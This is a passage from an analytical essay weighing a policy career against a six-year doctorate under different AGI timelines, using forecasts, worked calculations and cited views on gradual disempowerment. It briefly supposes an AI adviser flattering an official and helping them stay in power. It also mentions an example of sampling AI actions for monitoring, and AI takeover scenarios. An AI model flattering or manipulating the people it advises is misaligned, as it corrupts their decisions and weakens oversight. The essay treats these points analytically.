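MacAskill and Moorhouse agree with this in some cases. A chemist who spends five years searching for new drugs by hand may find that AI can soon do this work far faster. 80,000 Hours likewise says that people should probably delay projects they could do better in five to ten years with advanced AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology and for technology that changes people's preferences. They expect both to come late, though they would like a few people to become experts.

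The argument is much weaker for questions about power. If a small group uses the AI of 2033 to seize a government, the superintelligence of 2034 will belong to that group, and nobody else will be able to use it to restore democracy. Some deals are also possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it. They could agree now to share, if they could make the agreement binding, but a country that already had superintelligence would have no reason to sign.

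Superintelligence might not speed up some other choices. A treaty can take years to negotiate. The US president who takes office in January 2033 will normally serve until January 2037, so in the fast case voters would choose the person in charge before superintelligence arrived. That person's AI adviser might be honest, or it might flatter them and help them stay in power. Officials might not use a good AI adviser, since they often choose human advisers for loyalty, and security rules can keep the best AI out of government offices.

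It can also make sense to agree early on rules that postpone a decision. Countries could agree not to send probes beyond the solar system until most of them approve, which would leave the question of who owns the stars to people with better information. Forethought's *Better Futures* lists explicitly temporary commitments as one way to keep options open. A temporary rule can become permanent if the people who benefit from it gain a veto, so it needs an end date that they can't easily change.

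People agree less on what to do about these problems today, and it is harder to find policies that would help than to show that the problems matter. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill urges the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the best ways to do good, to work on neglected subjects such as AI welfare and space governance. But Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* describes its proposals as only potential actions at this stage.

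Most of these replies support working before AGI on decisions that come after it. The student could do that in the policy job, by helping to draft a treaty or to get safe AI tools into government, so planning past 2032 doesn't by itself favour the doctorate. The best argument for the doctorate is that learning takes time. If people are still in charge in 2036, their decisions will depend partly on what they and their advisers already know, and it would be too late to start six years of training in AI rights when the first court case begins. This argument is strongest for questions likely to stay open after 2033, such as AI rights and wealth, but the student would need to start now to help prevent a coup in a fast takeoff.

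## Whether human work would still count after AGI

A decision can stay open for years without the student being able to influence it. Suppose a parliament is debating AI rights in 2036, and the student, who now has a doctorate on the subject, spends three months writing a report on which systems might be conscious. The legislators' AI wrote a better one in ten minutes, so the student's report doesn't affect the debate. A person's influence is the difference between what happens with their work and what would have happened without it. If AI does all cognitive work better and more cheaply, that difference could be close to zero for almost everyone, however long takeoff lasts.

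Someone who makes this objection can accept that important questions will stay open long after AGI. They deny the third premise, that people will keep some influence over the answers, and the fourth, that the skills and positions people build now will keep some of their value.

The example also shows a gap in the objection. The legislators' influence comes from their legal right to vote, which they would keep even if AI understood every bill better than they did. The student therefore needs to know how much influence of this kind a person could get and how long it would last.

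### Why comparative advantage does not settle the matter

Economists often answer worries about automation with the principle of comparative advantage. A worker who is worse at everything can still be worth hiring, because the better worker can't do everything at once. Suppose that in an hour an AI can write 50 memos or check 100 files, while a person can write one memo or check ten files. If the person spends an hour checking files, the AI saves six minutes and can write five more memos. The employer gains if the person's hourly wage is less than the cost of six minutes of AI time.

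That cost could be very low. If an hour of AI time costs $20, the person can earn at most $2 an hour, and if the price of AI halves every year, the limit falls to about 6 cents after five years. The employer would also stop hiring people if correcting their mistakes cost more than their work saved. Comparative advantage means there is something to gain from trade, but it doesn't guarantee a wage anyone could live on. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi complains that economic arguments about AI often rest on unstated assumptions. One here is that people could still afford land and energy that AI might use more productively.

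Wages could rise a long way before they fall. Todd's *How not to lose your job to AI*, published by 80,000 Hours, gives the example of cash machines, which reduced the number of tellers per bank branch from 21 to 13. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and the total number of tellers rose for two decades. It began to fall after 2008, as customers moved to online banking. An economic model by Epoch AI produces a similar pattern for all workers, with wages rising about tenfold and then collapsing in the late 2030s, when AI takes over the last tasks. If people remain necessary for just 1% of tasks, wages in the model keep rising indefinitely. The teller example covers only one occupation, so forecasts for the whole economy rest on models, and the long-run result of this one depends on whether AI can do that last 1% of tasks.

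A high wage would not necessarily bring influence. Todd told 80,000 Hours that some of the surviving work might be in "relational jobs", Alex Imas's term for jobs where people want the service partly because a human provides it. A nanny in 2040 might earn ten times what nannies earn now without gaining any say over an arms treaty, while a judge who earns less than the nanny might still be able to order a company to switch off an AI system.

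### Capital, labour and power

Many people have influence today because someone else needs their work. L Rudolf L (2024) argues in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* that AI able to replace human labour would take away this influence and make money more powerful.

It is hard now to turn money into outstanding work. Talent is scarce, buyers often can't recognise it outside their own field, and the best people may care more about a mission than a salary. With AI, these obstacles mostly disappear. Anyone who could pay for the chips could run as many copies of a brilliant AI researcher as they liked, and the copies would work on whatever the buyer chose.

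Governments would also have less reason to look after people. A modern state does better if its citizens are educated and prosperous, because it needs their work, and they can strike if it treats them badly. If AI ran the economy and the army, a government could ignore its citizens with few consequences for itself. L Rudolf L thinks politics might be one of the careers AI affects least, because most people want human politicians and politicians write the rules. But outsiders would find it much harder to rise through business, science or ideas, so whoever had wealth and power when AI replaced labour might keep them permanently.

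One of his examples is weak. He says SpaceX overtook Blue Origin despite having much less money, but a reader replied in the comments on *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* that SpaceX has never had less. He could rely instead on his example of the Wright brothers, who beat a well-funded rival with the resources of a bicycle shop.

Another reader pointed out that Roman emperors, medieval lords and the industrialists of the Gilded Age all thought their power was permanent, and that technological change proved them wrong. These examples are real evidence, but those changes usually gave other people new ways to earn money or fight, and AI that did all the work and fighting might not. A reader's example of Google has the same problem. Google had more money, chips and data than OpenAI and Anthropic and still fell behind them, but this happened while AI research still depended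 on scarce human talent, a condition L Rudolf L expects to end.

A more promising reply is that when AI makes most results easy to produce, power will move to the people who control what is still scarce, and they may not be today's rich. Permission to build could be one of the things that stay scarce. If any investor can design a power station in an afternoon, the official who approves the site may have more power than before.

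### How influence could fade without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humanity as a whole could lose influence even if every AI system did what its owner asked. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well largely because they need people in order to function. In the United States, payments for labour have made up around 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Companies mostly make what people want because people have earned the money to buy it.

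Suppose a company replaces its managers with AI because a competitor has already done so. Its costs fall, and it spends some of the profit on lobbying against limits on automation. Other companies do the same, and wages become a smaller share of national income. Households then have less effect on what the economy produces. The government gets more of its tax from AI companies and less from workers, so it has more reason to listen to the companies. The government also automates the police, who could once have refused an order to break up a protest. Nobody planned to take power away from people, but companies that refused to automate would have lost business to those that did.

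The government could pay everyone an income to make up for lost wages. Kulveit and colleagues warn that people would then depend on the government for money just as it stopped needing their taxes.

People might not notice the change for a long time. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people grow richer but make a shrinking share of the decisions. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford what they need to live.

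The closest historical evidence comes from countries that depend on oil revenue. Their governments rely less on taxing citizens, and Kulveit and colleagues cite them as examples of states that can act more independently of their people. L Rudolf L's most hopeful comparison is also to an oil state, Norway, where the wealth benefits almost everyone. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, which suggests that institutions matter a great deal if they are in place before the money arrives. Applying this evidence to AI is an inference, however. Oil states still need human soldiers and officials, whom AI might replace, so AI could weaken people's position much further.

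*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment all assume, some only implicitly, that AI will keep progressing without interruption. A war, a financial crash or an agreed pause could interrupt that progress and give people time to respond.

How fast this happens depends on how quickly institutions hand their work to AI, so the slow adoption described earlier would delay it. If it took 15 years, the student's influence would decline through the 2030s and 2040s, much like the curve with a long tail. A slow takeoff would give the student more years to work, but each would probably count for less than the one before.

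### Influence that does not require being better than AI

Legal authority is the clearest example. A regulation takes effect because a minister signs it, and a better-informed AI can't sign in the minister's place until someone changes the law. Officials could therefore keep formal authority for many years but lose real authority much sooner. An official who receives 50 AI recommendations a day, but has time to read only five properly, approves the other 45 on trust. Human decisions could also start to seem too expensive. 80,000 Hours imagines an AI judge that decides cases almost instantly, for almost nothing, and has proved more accurate and impartial than human judges. Society might not be willing to keep a slower and worse system just so that a person stays in charge. Elected office would probably last longer than most appointments because voters choose who holds it, although a coup could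 end it in a day.

Trust between people could matter in a negotiation. Two diplomats who have known each other for ten years may believe each other's assurances when neither would believe the other side's AI. This advantage could last while both stay in their posts, perhaps a decade, but it would end if either left. Trust would also matter less as governments found better ways to verify agreements. A general preference for dealing with humans gives human workers weaker protection. 80,000 Hours notes that most people would rather have a live musician at their wedding, but usually play a recording because it is much cheaper and easier.

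Owning capital could bring more influence than it does now. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) use hammers to explain why. A person with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so when the rich accumulated equipment in the past, each piece became less valuable and each worker more valuable. Capital's share of income in developed countries has stayed between 20% and 40%. If robots can use the hammers, extra equipment keeps its value and capital's share could approach 100%. This prediction is an inference from the claim about the past, which has good support, including a review of 77 studies on how easily capital replaces labour in the US economy. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht replies that accumulation alone would have this effect only if the return on capital always stayed high enough to reward further saving, however much capital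 there was. A shortage of land could prevent that.

Most people own too little to gain much influence this way. According to *Capital in the 22nd Century*, about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and poorer owners hold much of their wealth in houses, which contribute nothing to an automated economy. If the student's savings grow by 5% a year while the world's wealth grows by 30% a year, after ten years the student will be 63% richer, but their share of world wealth will have fallen by 88%. Taxes or confiscation could remove an owner's influence faster. Fraud could too, because investments will keep their value only if investors can still get reliable information, as *Keeping capital is the challenge* argues.

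The right to instruct AI systems might matter more than owning them. Todd imagines each person directing and checking thousands of AIs and robots, like a chief executive on a small scale. But an employer can quickly withdraw access, and a manager who passes the owner's wishes to a team of AIs is useful only until AI can manage the team itself, perhaps a year or two after AGI. Even the owner could lose control. A reader of L Rudolf L's essay suggested that if powerful people have to rely on vastly superintelligent advisers to get what they want, the advisers may be the ones in charge.

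Someone also has to decide what the systems are for. A better AI could estimate how likely a chatbot is to be conscious, but a parliament would still have to choose how much risk of cruelty to accept. Human judgement about goals would count for less if AI could predict what people would decide after long reflection, or if it persuaded them to want something else. Nobody knows how soon either could happen. Even a person with excellent judgement needs a vote, a job or an audience for that judgement to affect anything. The student's doctorate could improve their judgement without giving them any of these.

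Physical work is likely to resist automation for longer than office work, because people have to build the robots first. 80,000 Hours estimates that automating all manual jobs would take about a billion robots. If factories made two million in the first year and doubled their output annually, they would need about nine years to make that many. Until then, electricians could refuse to finish a data centre, and inspectors could visit one to check that its owners were obeying a treaty. A union of electricians might have a lot of power, though a single electrician has little. Superintelligence could speed up robot production, so this influence might last only a few years after a fast takeoff.

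### Which career capital could survive

Todd's article for 80,000 Hours gives four tests for skills that should gain value as automation spreads. The skill should be hard for AI to perform, useful for deploying AI, used to make something people would want much more of if it became cheaper, and hard for other people to learn. An electrician who specialises in data centres does well on all four. An accountant does badly on the third, because most people need only one tax return a year however cheap it is. Todd rates the skill of getting policies through a government highly, because it involves messy problems that take years and because people will want humans to make the decisions.

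These tests are most useful before AGI and while firms are still adopting it. Once AI can do nearly all cognitive work, no office skill will be hard for it, and people will be useful for deploying AI only where it can't deploy itself. The skills that remain valuable will mostly be those used in positions that people want a human to hold.

The table gives rough judgements about what would be left of the student's career capital in each case, assuming that people are still in charge.

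| Career capital | Ten years after AGI, slow takeoff | One year after AGI, fast takeoff | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine technical skill | Very little | Very little | Evidence: AI already does much of this work |
| Research taste | Some, if people still choose what to study | Useful for months at most | Some evidence that AI is catching up; otherwise reasoning |
| Seniority in government | High, if the post still has real authority | High, if decisions still go through government | Evidence that laws change slowly; otherwise reasoning |
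| Reputation | Moderate, if the person keeps renewing it | High among people who already know them | Reasoning |
| Networks | High only if contacts keep their posts | High | Reasoning |
| Savings | Enough for independence, but little power | Uncertain, because property rights might not hold | Evidence on who owns wealth now; otherwise reasoning |

Routine technical skill may rise in value before it falls. Todd told 80,000 Hours that engineers who direct coding agents say they are busier than before because they have so much AI-written code to review. He thinks spending a month or two learning to program might be more worthwhile than it used to be, while spending years on it might be less worthwhile.

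Research taste should stay valuable longer, because it takes years to find out whether a research direction was good, which makes the skill hard to train. But AI already beats people more often than not in Anthropic's test of research decisions, so the skill might not stay valuable for long.

In 2023 Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, described a way to use such expertise while it is still useful. A researcher could spend years on one problem that will matter when AI becomes dangerous, to prepare to lead a research group made up of AIs. The researcher would already know which approaches had failed and which results to distrust. Shlegeris imagined that the head of safety at an AI company would be delighted to hire someone who had spent four years thinking about little besides that problem.

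He gave the example of a company whose AI takes so many actions that people can review only about 0.1% of them. Suppose it takes a million actions a day, ten of them dangerous, and people check 1,000 at random. They have about a 1% chance of finding at least one dangerous action. If an expert can narrow the search to 100,000 actions that include all ten, checking 1,000 of those raises the chance to almost 10%.

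A doctorate could be good preparation for directing AI research, even if AI could write the thesis in a day by the time the student finished it. But the student would need to be ready during the period when AI can do most of the research and still needs people to direct it. If AGI arrives in 2032 and AI leads its own research soon afterwards, a doctorate that ends in 2033 is probably too late. The student would also need an organisation to give them AI systems to direct.

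Seniority in government combines skill with a position. Todd guesses, without offering a measurement, that someone who has worked their way up for ten years could have 10 or even 100 times as much ability to help as a new graduate. An AI could help the graduate catch up by learning the procedures and the history of past disputes, but it couldn't give the graduate the official's right to attend a meeting or sign an order.

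Getting such a position could become harder. Kulveit and colleagues expect employers to invest less in training people for work that AI may soon do, and 80,000 Hours expects organisations to have fewer junior staff and more managers who oversee AI. A government department that kept all its senior officials after AGI might stop hiring new ones. This counts against the doctorate even in a slow takeoff, because the student could graduate in 2033 with valuable knowledge but no entry-level jobs to apply for. 80,000 Hours advises caution about starting a PhD, partly because AI's effects are hard to predict. It thinks a PhD could still be worthwhile for someone who can do useful work during it or who expects slower progress.

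Reputation might be easier to keep than to acquire. L Rudolf L suspects that a flood of AI-written ideas would make it much harder for any human thinker to stand out. Someone whom ministers already trusted in 2030 might still get their attention in 2035, while an equally good newcomer's work could go unnoticed among thousands of AI-written papers. The student's network could also lose value through no fault of their own, since they would lose half of their access if half of their contacts left government.

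L Rudolf L says readers mostly discussed inequality between people and whether saving money is good preparation for AGI, though neither was his main point. One reader argued against saving money to spend after AGI, because a person who owned a whole planet would live hardly any better than one who owned half. Another replied that more money might buy a longer life. For someone who wants influence, savings are probably most useful before AGI. A year's living expenses would let the student take an unpaid fellowship in 2031 or resign from a company they thought was acting dangerously.

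### The same official in two takeoffs

Suppose the student takes the policy job. By 2032, the year AGI arrives, they are an official who can order an AI company to suspend a system for a safety review.

If takeoff is fast, the official's career capital is almost intact in 2033. The law is the same, most of their contacts still have their jobs, and people at AI companies still answer their calls. But an order requires 30 days' notice, and if AI research runs at ten times its old pace, the company makes ten months of progress in that time. The official can't tell whether the new system is safe without asking another AI, possibly one from the same company. Still, if they find a way to act within days, that one order could matter more than the rest of their career. By 2034, when superintelligence arrives, the company may be able to ignore such an order.

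If takeoff is slow, by 2042 the official has had ten years to learn how to work with AGI and might run the department. Most of the junior staff have gone, and AI drafts every order. If the official has kept enough independent experts to check the drafts, and has rejected some drafts, they could have more influence than in 2032. If they have signed every draft unread since 2037, they have lost most of their influence, and the legislature might reasonably ask why the job still exists. The pressures that Kulveit and colleagues describe would have had a decade to push the department towards this loss of influence, whereas in a fast takeoff they would hardly have started.

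If the student had chosen the doctorate, by 2033 they might know more about AI rights than anyone in the department, but they would have no power to sign an order. In a fast takeoff, they would have a few months to find an official who would listen. In a slow one, they could spend several years earning a post of their own, if the department was still hiring people.

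## How to weigh years before and after AGI

The policy job does better in some futures and the doctorate in others, so the student has to add up what each would achieve across all of them. One way to do this is to multiply three numbers for each year t and add the results:

V = Σ Pₜ × Lₜ × Aₜ

Pₜ is the chance that people still have influence over the outcome in year t. Lₜ is leverage, or how much a given effort would achieve that year if people still have influence. Aₜ is the student's ability by then, including skills, contacts and any official powers. Pₜ and Lₜ together make up the weight wₜ, which is how much work done in year t can still matter. The doctorate lowers Aₜ for six years and raises it afterwards, so it is the better choice only if the later gain makes up for the earlier loss.

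### Lawsen's calculation

Alex Lawsen, then an adviser at 80,000 Hours, made a simple estimate of how a six-year delay affects the value of a career in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* (2023). He used the Metaculus forecast at the time, which gave a 9% chance that AGI had already arrived and a 41% chance that it would arrive after January 2029, six years later. A person who started work immediately therefore had a 91% chance of starting before AGI, compared with 41% for someone who started six years later. If work after AGI counts for nothing, the delay reduces the career's value to 41/91, or 45%, of what it would have been. The delay is still worthwhile if it makes the person more than 2.2 times as effective.

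Lawsen thought it very unlikely that work after AGI would be totally useless. If a year of work after AGI is worth a quarter as much as a year before it, the delayed career keeps about 59% of its value, and the person needs to become only 1.7 times as effective to make up for the delay.

The forecast is almost four years old and its numbers are out of date, but Lawsen's warning against reading the median as a predicted arrival date still applies. The median was July 2027, yet the forecasters gave only a 7% chance that AGI would arrive in 2027, and an 11% chance that it would not arrive before 2050.

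His calculation is also a shortcut, because it compares only the chance that AGI hasn't arrived by the first day of work, whereas a career produces something every year. The shortcut gives the right answer if the chance of AGI arriving in a given year, provided it hasn't arrived already, is the same every year. Otherwise the student has to add up what each year of work is expected to produce before AGI.

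### An illustration with three possible dates

The numbers in this illustration are invented. Suppose that instead of assuming AGI will arrive in 2032, the student thinks it will arrive 3 years (30% likely), 8 years (40%) or 20 years (30%) after 2027. They can start work in 2027 or train for six years first. Assume for now that they achieve nothing during training and that every year of work before AGI is equally valuable. The table shows the years of useful work in each case, first if their influence ends when AGI arrives and then if it lasts twelve more years.

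| AGI arrives | Chance | Start now, influence ends at AGI | Train first, influence ends at AGI | Start now, twelve more years | Train first, twelve more years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 30% | 3 | 0 | 15 | 9 |
| 2035 | 40% | 8 | 2 | 20 | 14 |
| 2047 | 30% | 20 | 14 | 32 | 26 |
| Average | | 10.1 | 5.0 | 22.1 | 16.1 |

If influence ends at AGI, training has to multiply what the student achieves each year by 10.1 ÷ 5.0, or 2.02. If the twelve further years count in full, the figure is 22.1 ÷ 16.1, or 1.37.

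Each of the twelve years after AGI could also count as a quarter of a year before it. A student who starts now gets all twelve, which adds 12 ÷ 4 = 3 years and brings their total to 13.1. A student who trains first misses three of the twelve if AGI comes in 2030, so on average they get 11.1 years after AGI. A quarter of that is 2.775, for a total of 7.775. To match starting now, training then has to multiply yearly impact by 13.1 ÷ 7.775, or 1.68.

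A weight of a quarter could mean that people certainly keep a quarter of their influence, or that they have a one in four chance of keeping all of it. The sum is the same either way. It also doesn't depend much on the choice of twelve years. 80,000 Hours uses a range of one to ten years for how long unusual opportunities continue after AGI. Counting each of those years in full would give 1.95 for one year and 1.43 for ten.

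Treating the median as a fixed date would have badly misled the student. If AGI were certain to arrive in 2035 and influence ended then, training would leave two years of work instead of eight, and the student would have to become four times as effective to compensate. Spreading the forecast over three dates halves that requirement, even though one of the dates is earlier, because 4.2 of the 5.0 years that remain after training come from the 2047 case. On these assumptions, a student who trains first is mostly betting on late AGI. If influence continues in full for another twelve years after AGI, the 2047 case supplies less than half of the total.

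The illustration gives every date the same number of years after AGI, but early AGI and a fast takeoff probably go together. Suppose there are no useful years after AGI in the 2030 case, six in the 2035 case and twelve in the 2047 case. The average is still six, but training has to multiply yearly impact by only 1.46, compared with 1.59 if every case had six. The link helps the doctorate slightly in this comparison because it removes years after 2030 that the student would have spent partly in training, and adds years after 2047 when the student would already have the degree.

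### What the improvement has to beat

Students do some useful work during a six-year PhD. Lawsen compares a PhD to an entry-level research job, although the first year or two of an American PhD often consists largely of classes. He mentions Collin Burns, who published a notable paper in the second year of his PhD. If the student does a third as much useful work during the PhD as they would in the job, the multipliers in the illustration fall from 2.02, 1.68 and 1.37 to 1.68, 1.46 and 1.25.

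The student would also get better at the job by doing it. Lawsen argues that a PhD mostly replaces the most junior years of a career, when a person is still learning the basics, and doesn't delay every later year by the same amount. Suppose the student would be half as effective in their first six years in government as they would be afterwards. The student then gives up less by doing a doctorate, because it replaces those less effective years. If they did no useful work during it and influence ends at AGI, the doctorate would have to make them 1.51 times as effective as an official with six years of experience. That falls to 1.19 times if twelve more years count in full. A doctorate that leaves the student no more capable than that official is a loss on any forecast.

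This comparison is misleading for jobs that require a PhD. A student who skips the PhD can't start the same job six years earlier and has to take a different path, which could be much better or much worse for reasons unrelated to AGI. Lawsen therefore thinks that how well a particular PhD suits a particular person matters more than the AGI forecast. A reader objected that timelines still matter, because if they are shorter, a PhD might have to suit someone better to be worth doing.

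Shorter training is much easier to justify. In a May 2026 interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever*, Todd said that a year spent becoming 20% more productive makes up for the lost work in roughly four or five years, so it is worthwhile even for someone with a five-year horizon. This is slightly too generous if the five years include the training. Four years at 1.2 times the old output produce only 4.8 years' worth of work instead of 5, and the person breaks even only after six years. A little useful work during the training year would close the gap, though, and Todd says many people can find ways to increase their impact by much more than 20%.

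### Why work now may be worth more than work later

The calculations so far treat a year of work in 2028 as equal to one in 2038, provided both come before AGI. A reader replied to Lawsen that this considerably understates the urgency. The reader thought the AI safety community was growing by at least 40% a year and, if timelines were short, would probably still be growing by 10–20% a year when the danger arrived. Someone who recruits people a year earlier gives them an extra year to recruit others. The reader concluded that a year of this work is worth 3 to 10 times as much now as in ten years.

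The stated growth rates of 10% to 20% a year compound to a factor of about 2.6 to 6.2 over ten years. A factor of ten would take about 26% a year for the whole decade, though it could still be right if growth started at 40% and fell only gradually.

The field's growth doesn't settle which rate to use. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counts about 500 people working full-time on non-technical AI safety, such as policy and advocacy, and estimates that their number grew by about 30% a year. At that rate the field would be almost 14 times as large after a decade. But the analysis also finds that a straight line fits the data from 2010 to 2025 well, and linear growth is a smaller percentage each year. People also join a field for reasons other than recruitment, such as seeing what a new AI system can do, so the return on one more recruiter's work could be much lower than the growth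 rate.

The effect could still be large. The next table repeats the illustration, assuming that a year of work is worth 10% or 20% more than the same work a year later, both before and after AGI. It shows the factor by which training must multiply the student's effectiveness.

| Value of each year's work | Influence ends at AGI | Twelve more years at a quarter | Twelve more years in full |
|---|---|---|---|
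| The same every year | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 10% more than a year later | 3.3 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| 20% more than a year later | 5.4 | 4.5 | 3.2 |

A doctorate that made the student three times as effective would beat the job in five of these nine cases, but a doctorate that made them only one and a half times as effective would beat it in just one.

Direct work can also gain from an early start if some of it has to happen in sequence. The reader gave the example of 100 people working for one year and achieving far less than ten people working for ten years. Suppose a method for making AI safe takes four two-year stages of research, each of which must end before the next begins. A team that starts in 2027 finishes in 2035, when AGI arrives in the middle case of the illustration, while a team that starts in 2033 has completed only one stage by then, however many people it hires. The gain from starting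 early is hard to estimate because researchers seldom know in advance how many stages there will be.

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Toby Ord gave several reasons why the value of work depends on when it is done. He, too, was unsure about the need to do some work in sequence, and it was the reason he was least certain about. His examples from business suggested that this need requires starting a couple of years earlier at most. He was more confident about growth. An early hour spent building a movement might well produce a hundred hours of work later, at least until the people who are easiest to reach have joined. Growing too fast could also change a movement's values or cause it to collapse.

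Ord's main reason for waiting was what he called nearsightedness: the further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what would help. People who start early may work on the wrong problem or do by hand what later tools would make easy. He thought it quite plausible that direct research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, while work on growth or on choosing a better direction could be worth ten times as much. He recommended more work on growth and direction for about a decade, then more direct research. His advice relied on surveys that put human-level AI around 2040 or 2050. That decade has passed and most forecasts are now much earlier, so the same reasoning would favour more direct work today.

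Training often builds general abilities, which are useful whichever problem turns out to matter. Ord gives a university degree as an example of something people should do early, because finishing it sooner leaves more years to use the skills. A doctorate in a narrow subject is less broadly useful. If a student spends six years on AI rights and the urgent question in 2033 is how to inspect data centres, much of that specialist knowledge may be wasted.

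Lawsen accepted that the calculation should include the value of early work, but listed effects that favor later work. People working just before AGI will have a much clearer picture of it. Experienced researchers may also become more useful as a field grows, if most newcomers are junior and need direction. Both effects would reduce the table's yearly premium on early work, and might even reverse it for the kind of senior researcher that a doctorate produces.

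How easily a plan can be changed also matters. Lawsen noted that it is easier to drop out of a PhD than to get into one, so a student who starts one in 2027 can still leave if AGI seems close in 2029. But someone who prepares for late AGI may not learn of the mistake until AGI arrives, when it is too late to switch, whereas someone who prepares for early AGI can still train if it turns out to be late.

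### What Ord's broad timelines imply

Ord's more recent work supports slow projects more strongly. *Broad Timelines* argues that experts disagree so much about the date of transformative AI that nobody should plan around a narrow range. If a five-year book project keeps 80% of its expected value, as he estimates, its value before that reduction has to be 1.25 times that of an alternative with immediate benefits for the two to be equally good.

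This is a much smaller penalty than the illustration gives, partly because a book has most of its effect after it comes out, and Ord asks only whether that happens in time. A student deciding on a career also has to count the work they would have done in the meantime.

Ord says his figure leaves out the fact that AI safety and governance are likely to be more neglected now than later. This makes direct work more valuable now, and in some cases it matters more than the chance of being too late. As a rough guide, the yearly premiums of 10% and 20% multiply the value of immediate work by 1.6 and 2.5 over five years. The book would then have to be worth 2.0 or 3.1 times as much as the alternative, mostly because of neglect.

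After allowing for both effects, Ord guesses that if a person's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it would still be the best about half the time, because the best option is often several times better than the next one. His example is Giving What We Can, which he and MacAskill founded in 2009 to encourage people to donate part of their income. More than 10,000 people have since joined, so he estimates that it has had thousands of times the impact he could have had alone. This shows how large the gain from a slow project can be, but Ord chose a success, and most people who found an organisation do not get a result like that.

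The student's answer still depends on whose forecast they use. In March 2026, by Ord's reading, Kokotajlo gave a 63% chance that AI at least as good as top human experts would arrive before the next US presidential term ends in January 2033. That leaves a 37% chance that the student finishes the doctorate first. Ord's own forecast, for a more demanding milestone, implies a roughly 70% chance of finishing first. With Lawsen's shortcut, the doctorate would have to make the student about 2.7 times as effective on Kokotajlo's forecast and about 1.4 times as effective on Ord's. Both forecasts predate the news that led Lifland and colleagues to expect AGI sooner, so the student might now want to assume a lower chance of finishing first.

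Ord supports some extra effort on early AGI, since people are least prepared for it. He worries that professionals who already work on AI risk may have gone further and begun to bet on AGI coming early. The reader who replied to Lawsen suggested that if AGI is equally likely to take less than ten years, a medium length of time or longer, perhaps 70% of the whole community should work on the shortest case and 15% on each of the others.

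The reader didn't explain how they chose the split. If doubling the effort on a scenario always adds the same amount of value, the best share for each scenario is proportional to its probability times its leverage. With equal probabilities, giving 70% to the shortest case and 15% to each of the others implies that the shortest case has about 4.7 times as much leverage as either of them. If the student gave the 2030 and 2035 cases that much extra leverage and influence ended at AGI, training would have to multiply yearly impact by about 3.2. If twelve more years counted in full, the required multiple would still be only about 1.5, because the student could then use the training in the early cases too.

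Unlike one person, a community can have different people prepare for different scenarios. The 15% who prepare for late AGI should probably be those who gain most from waiting, and a student with little experience is more likely to be among them than someone who already runs a research team.

### When ability and leverage cross

Todd thinks people who ask how long they have should work out in which years they could have the most impact, rather than when AGI will arrive. He told The Cognitive Revolution that for someone focused on AI, those are probably the years immediately before and after AGI. In a slower takeoff, there could still be useful things to do 10 or 15 years later.

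Todd described the choice to 80,000 Hours as two curves: a person's ability to help rises with experience, while work on AI becomes less neglected and offers less leverage. Some people conclude from the falling curve that everyone should act as if AGI were very close. Others point out that a new student may not have graduated before AGI arrives in that scenario, and could help far more in a later one. Todd averages the two views and aims for a scenario slightly later than the shortest. He puts the best year for a person's impact where the curves cross.

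The impact of a year's work is ability multiplied by leverage. It keeps rising as long as ability grows by a larger percentage than leverage falls, and it peaks when the two percentages are equal. The crossing curves are a useful picture but not quite the right rule, because ability and leverage have no common unit, so where the curves cross depends on the scale used to draw them.

Suppose a graduate starts with an ability of 1 and gains 0.9 a year. After ten years their ability has grown tenfold, which is the lower end of Todd's guess for someone who rises through government. If leverage falls by 15% a year, their impact peaks after about five years. If there is also a 10% chance each year that their influence ends, the peak comes in less than three years. A senior official who already has an ability of 10 and gains the same 0.9 a year improves by only 9% in the first year, which is less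 than the 15% fall in leverage, so their impact is highest now.

However, the year in which a person's impact peaks is a poor guide to their total impact. Someone whose best year is the fifth still has an impact in the third and the tenth, and preparing only for the fifth could sacrifice both. The student should use the curves to judge which years deserve most weight, then add up the impact across all years.

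### Forethought's estimates of leverage

Leverage can also differ between scenarios, apart from how it changes over time within one. Forethought compared futures in which AI can do all of AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It considered two ways to improve the long-term future and calculated the impact of each as a product:

- For work to prevent an AI takeover, impact = reduction in the risk × value of the future if no takeover happens.
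- For work to improve the future otherwise, for example by preventing coups, impact = improvement in that value × chance of avoiding a takeover.

Each product includes a factor the person is not working on. For example, preventing an AI takeover achieves less if a dictator then seizes power, and a plan to prevent dictatorship achieves nothing if AI has already taken over.

Forethought thinks efforts to prevent AI takeover have the most leverage on timelines of 2 to 10 years. Within that range, people who can do direct work immediately have more leverage on shorter timelines, because few others are working on the problem and there is little time to train more. Funders have more leverage on longer ones, because they need time to find good uses for large sums and might eventually be able to pay for AI researchers. Efforts to improve the future in other ways probably have the most leverage on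 timelines of more than ten years. Forethought expects a lower risk of takeover in those scenarios, so an improvement is more likely to matter.

Two authors estimated the value of the future without a takeover. They assumed that nearly all of that value depends on reaching a near-best outcome, and multiplied the chances of avoiding each of four kinds of failure. Each cell gives the first author's estimate, then the second's.

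| Chance, given no AI takeover | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people don't end up controlling almost everything | 76%, 80.1% | 80%, 86.5% | 75%, 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe, such as war or a pandemic | 97%, 98.5% | 96%, 97% | 95%, 95.5% |
| Enough of the people in power have good enough values | 57%, 16% | 65%, 19.5% | 55%, 13.7% |
| They reflect well and can trade with people who disagree | 50%, 34.5% | 55%, 41.6% | 40%, 40.1% |
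| Product | 0.21, 0.044 | 0.27, 0.068 | 0.16, 0.042 |

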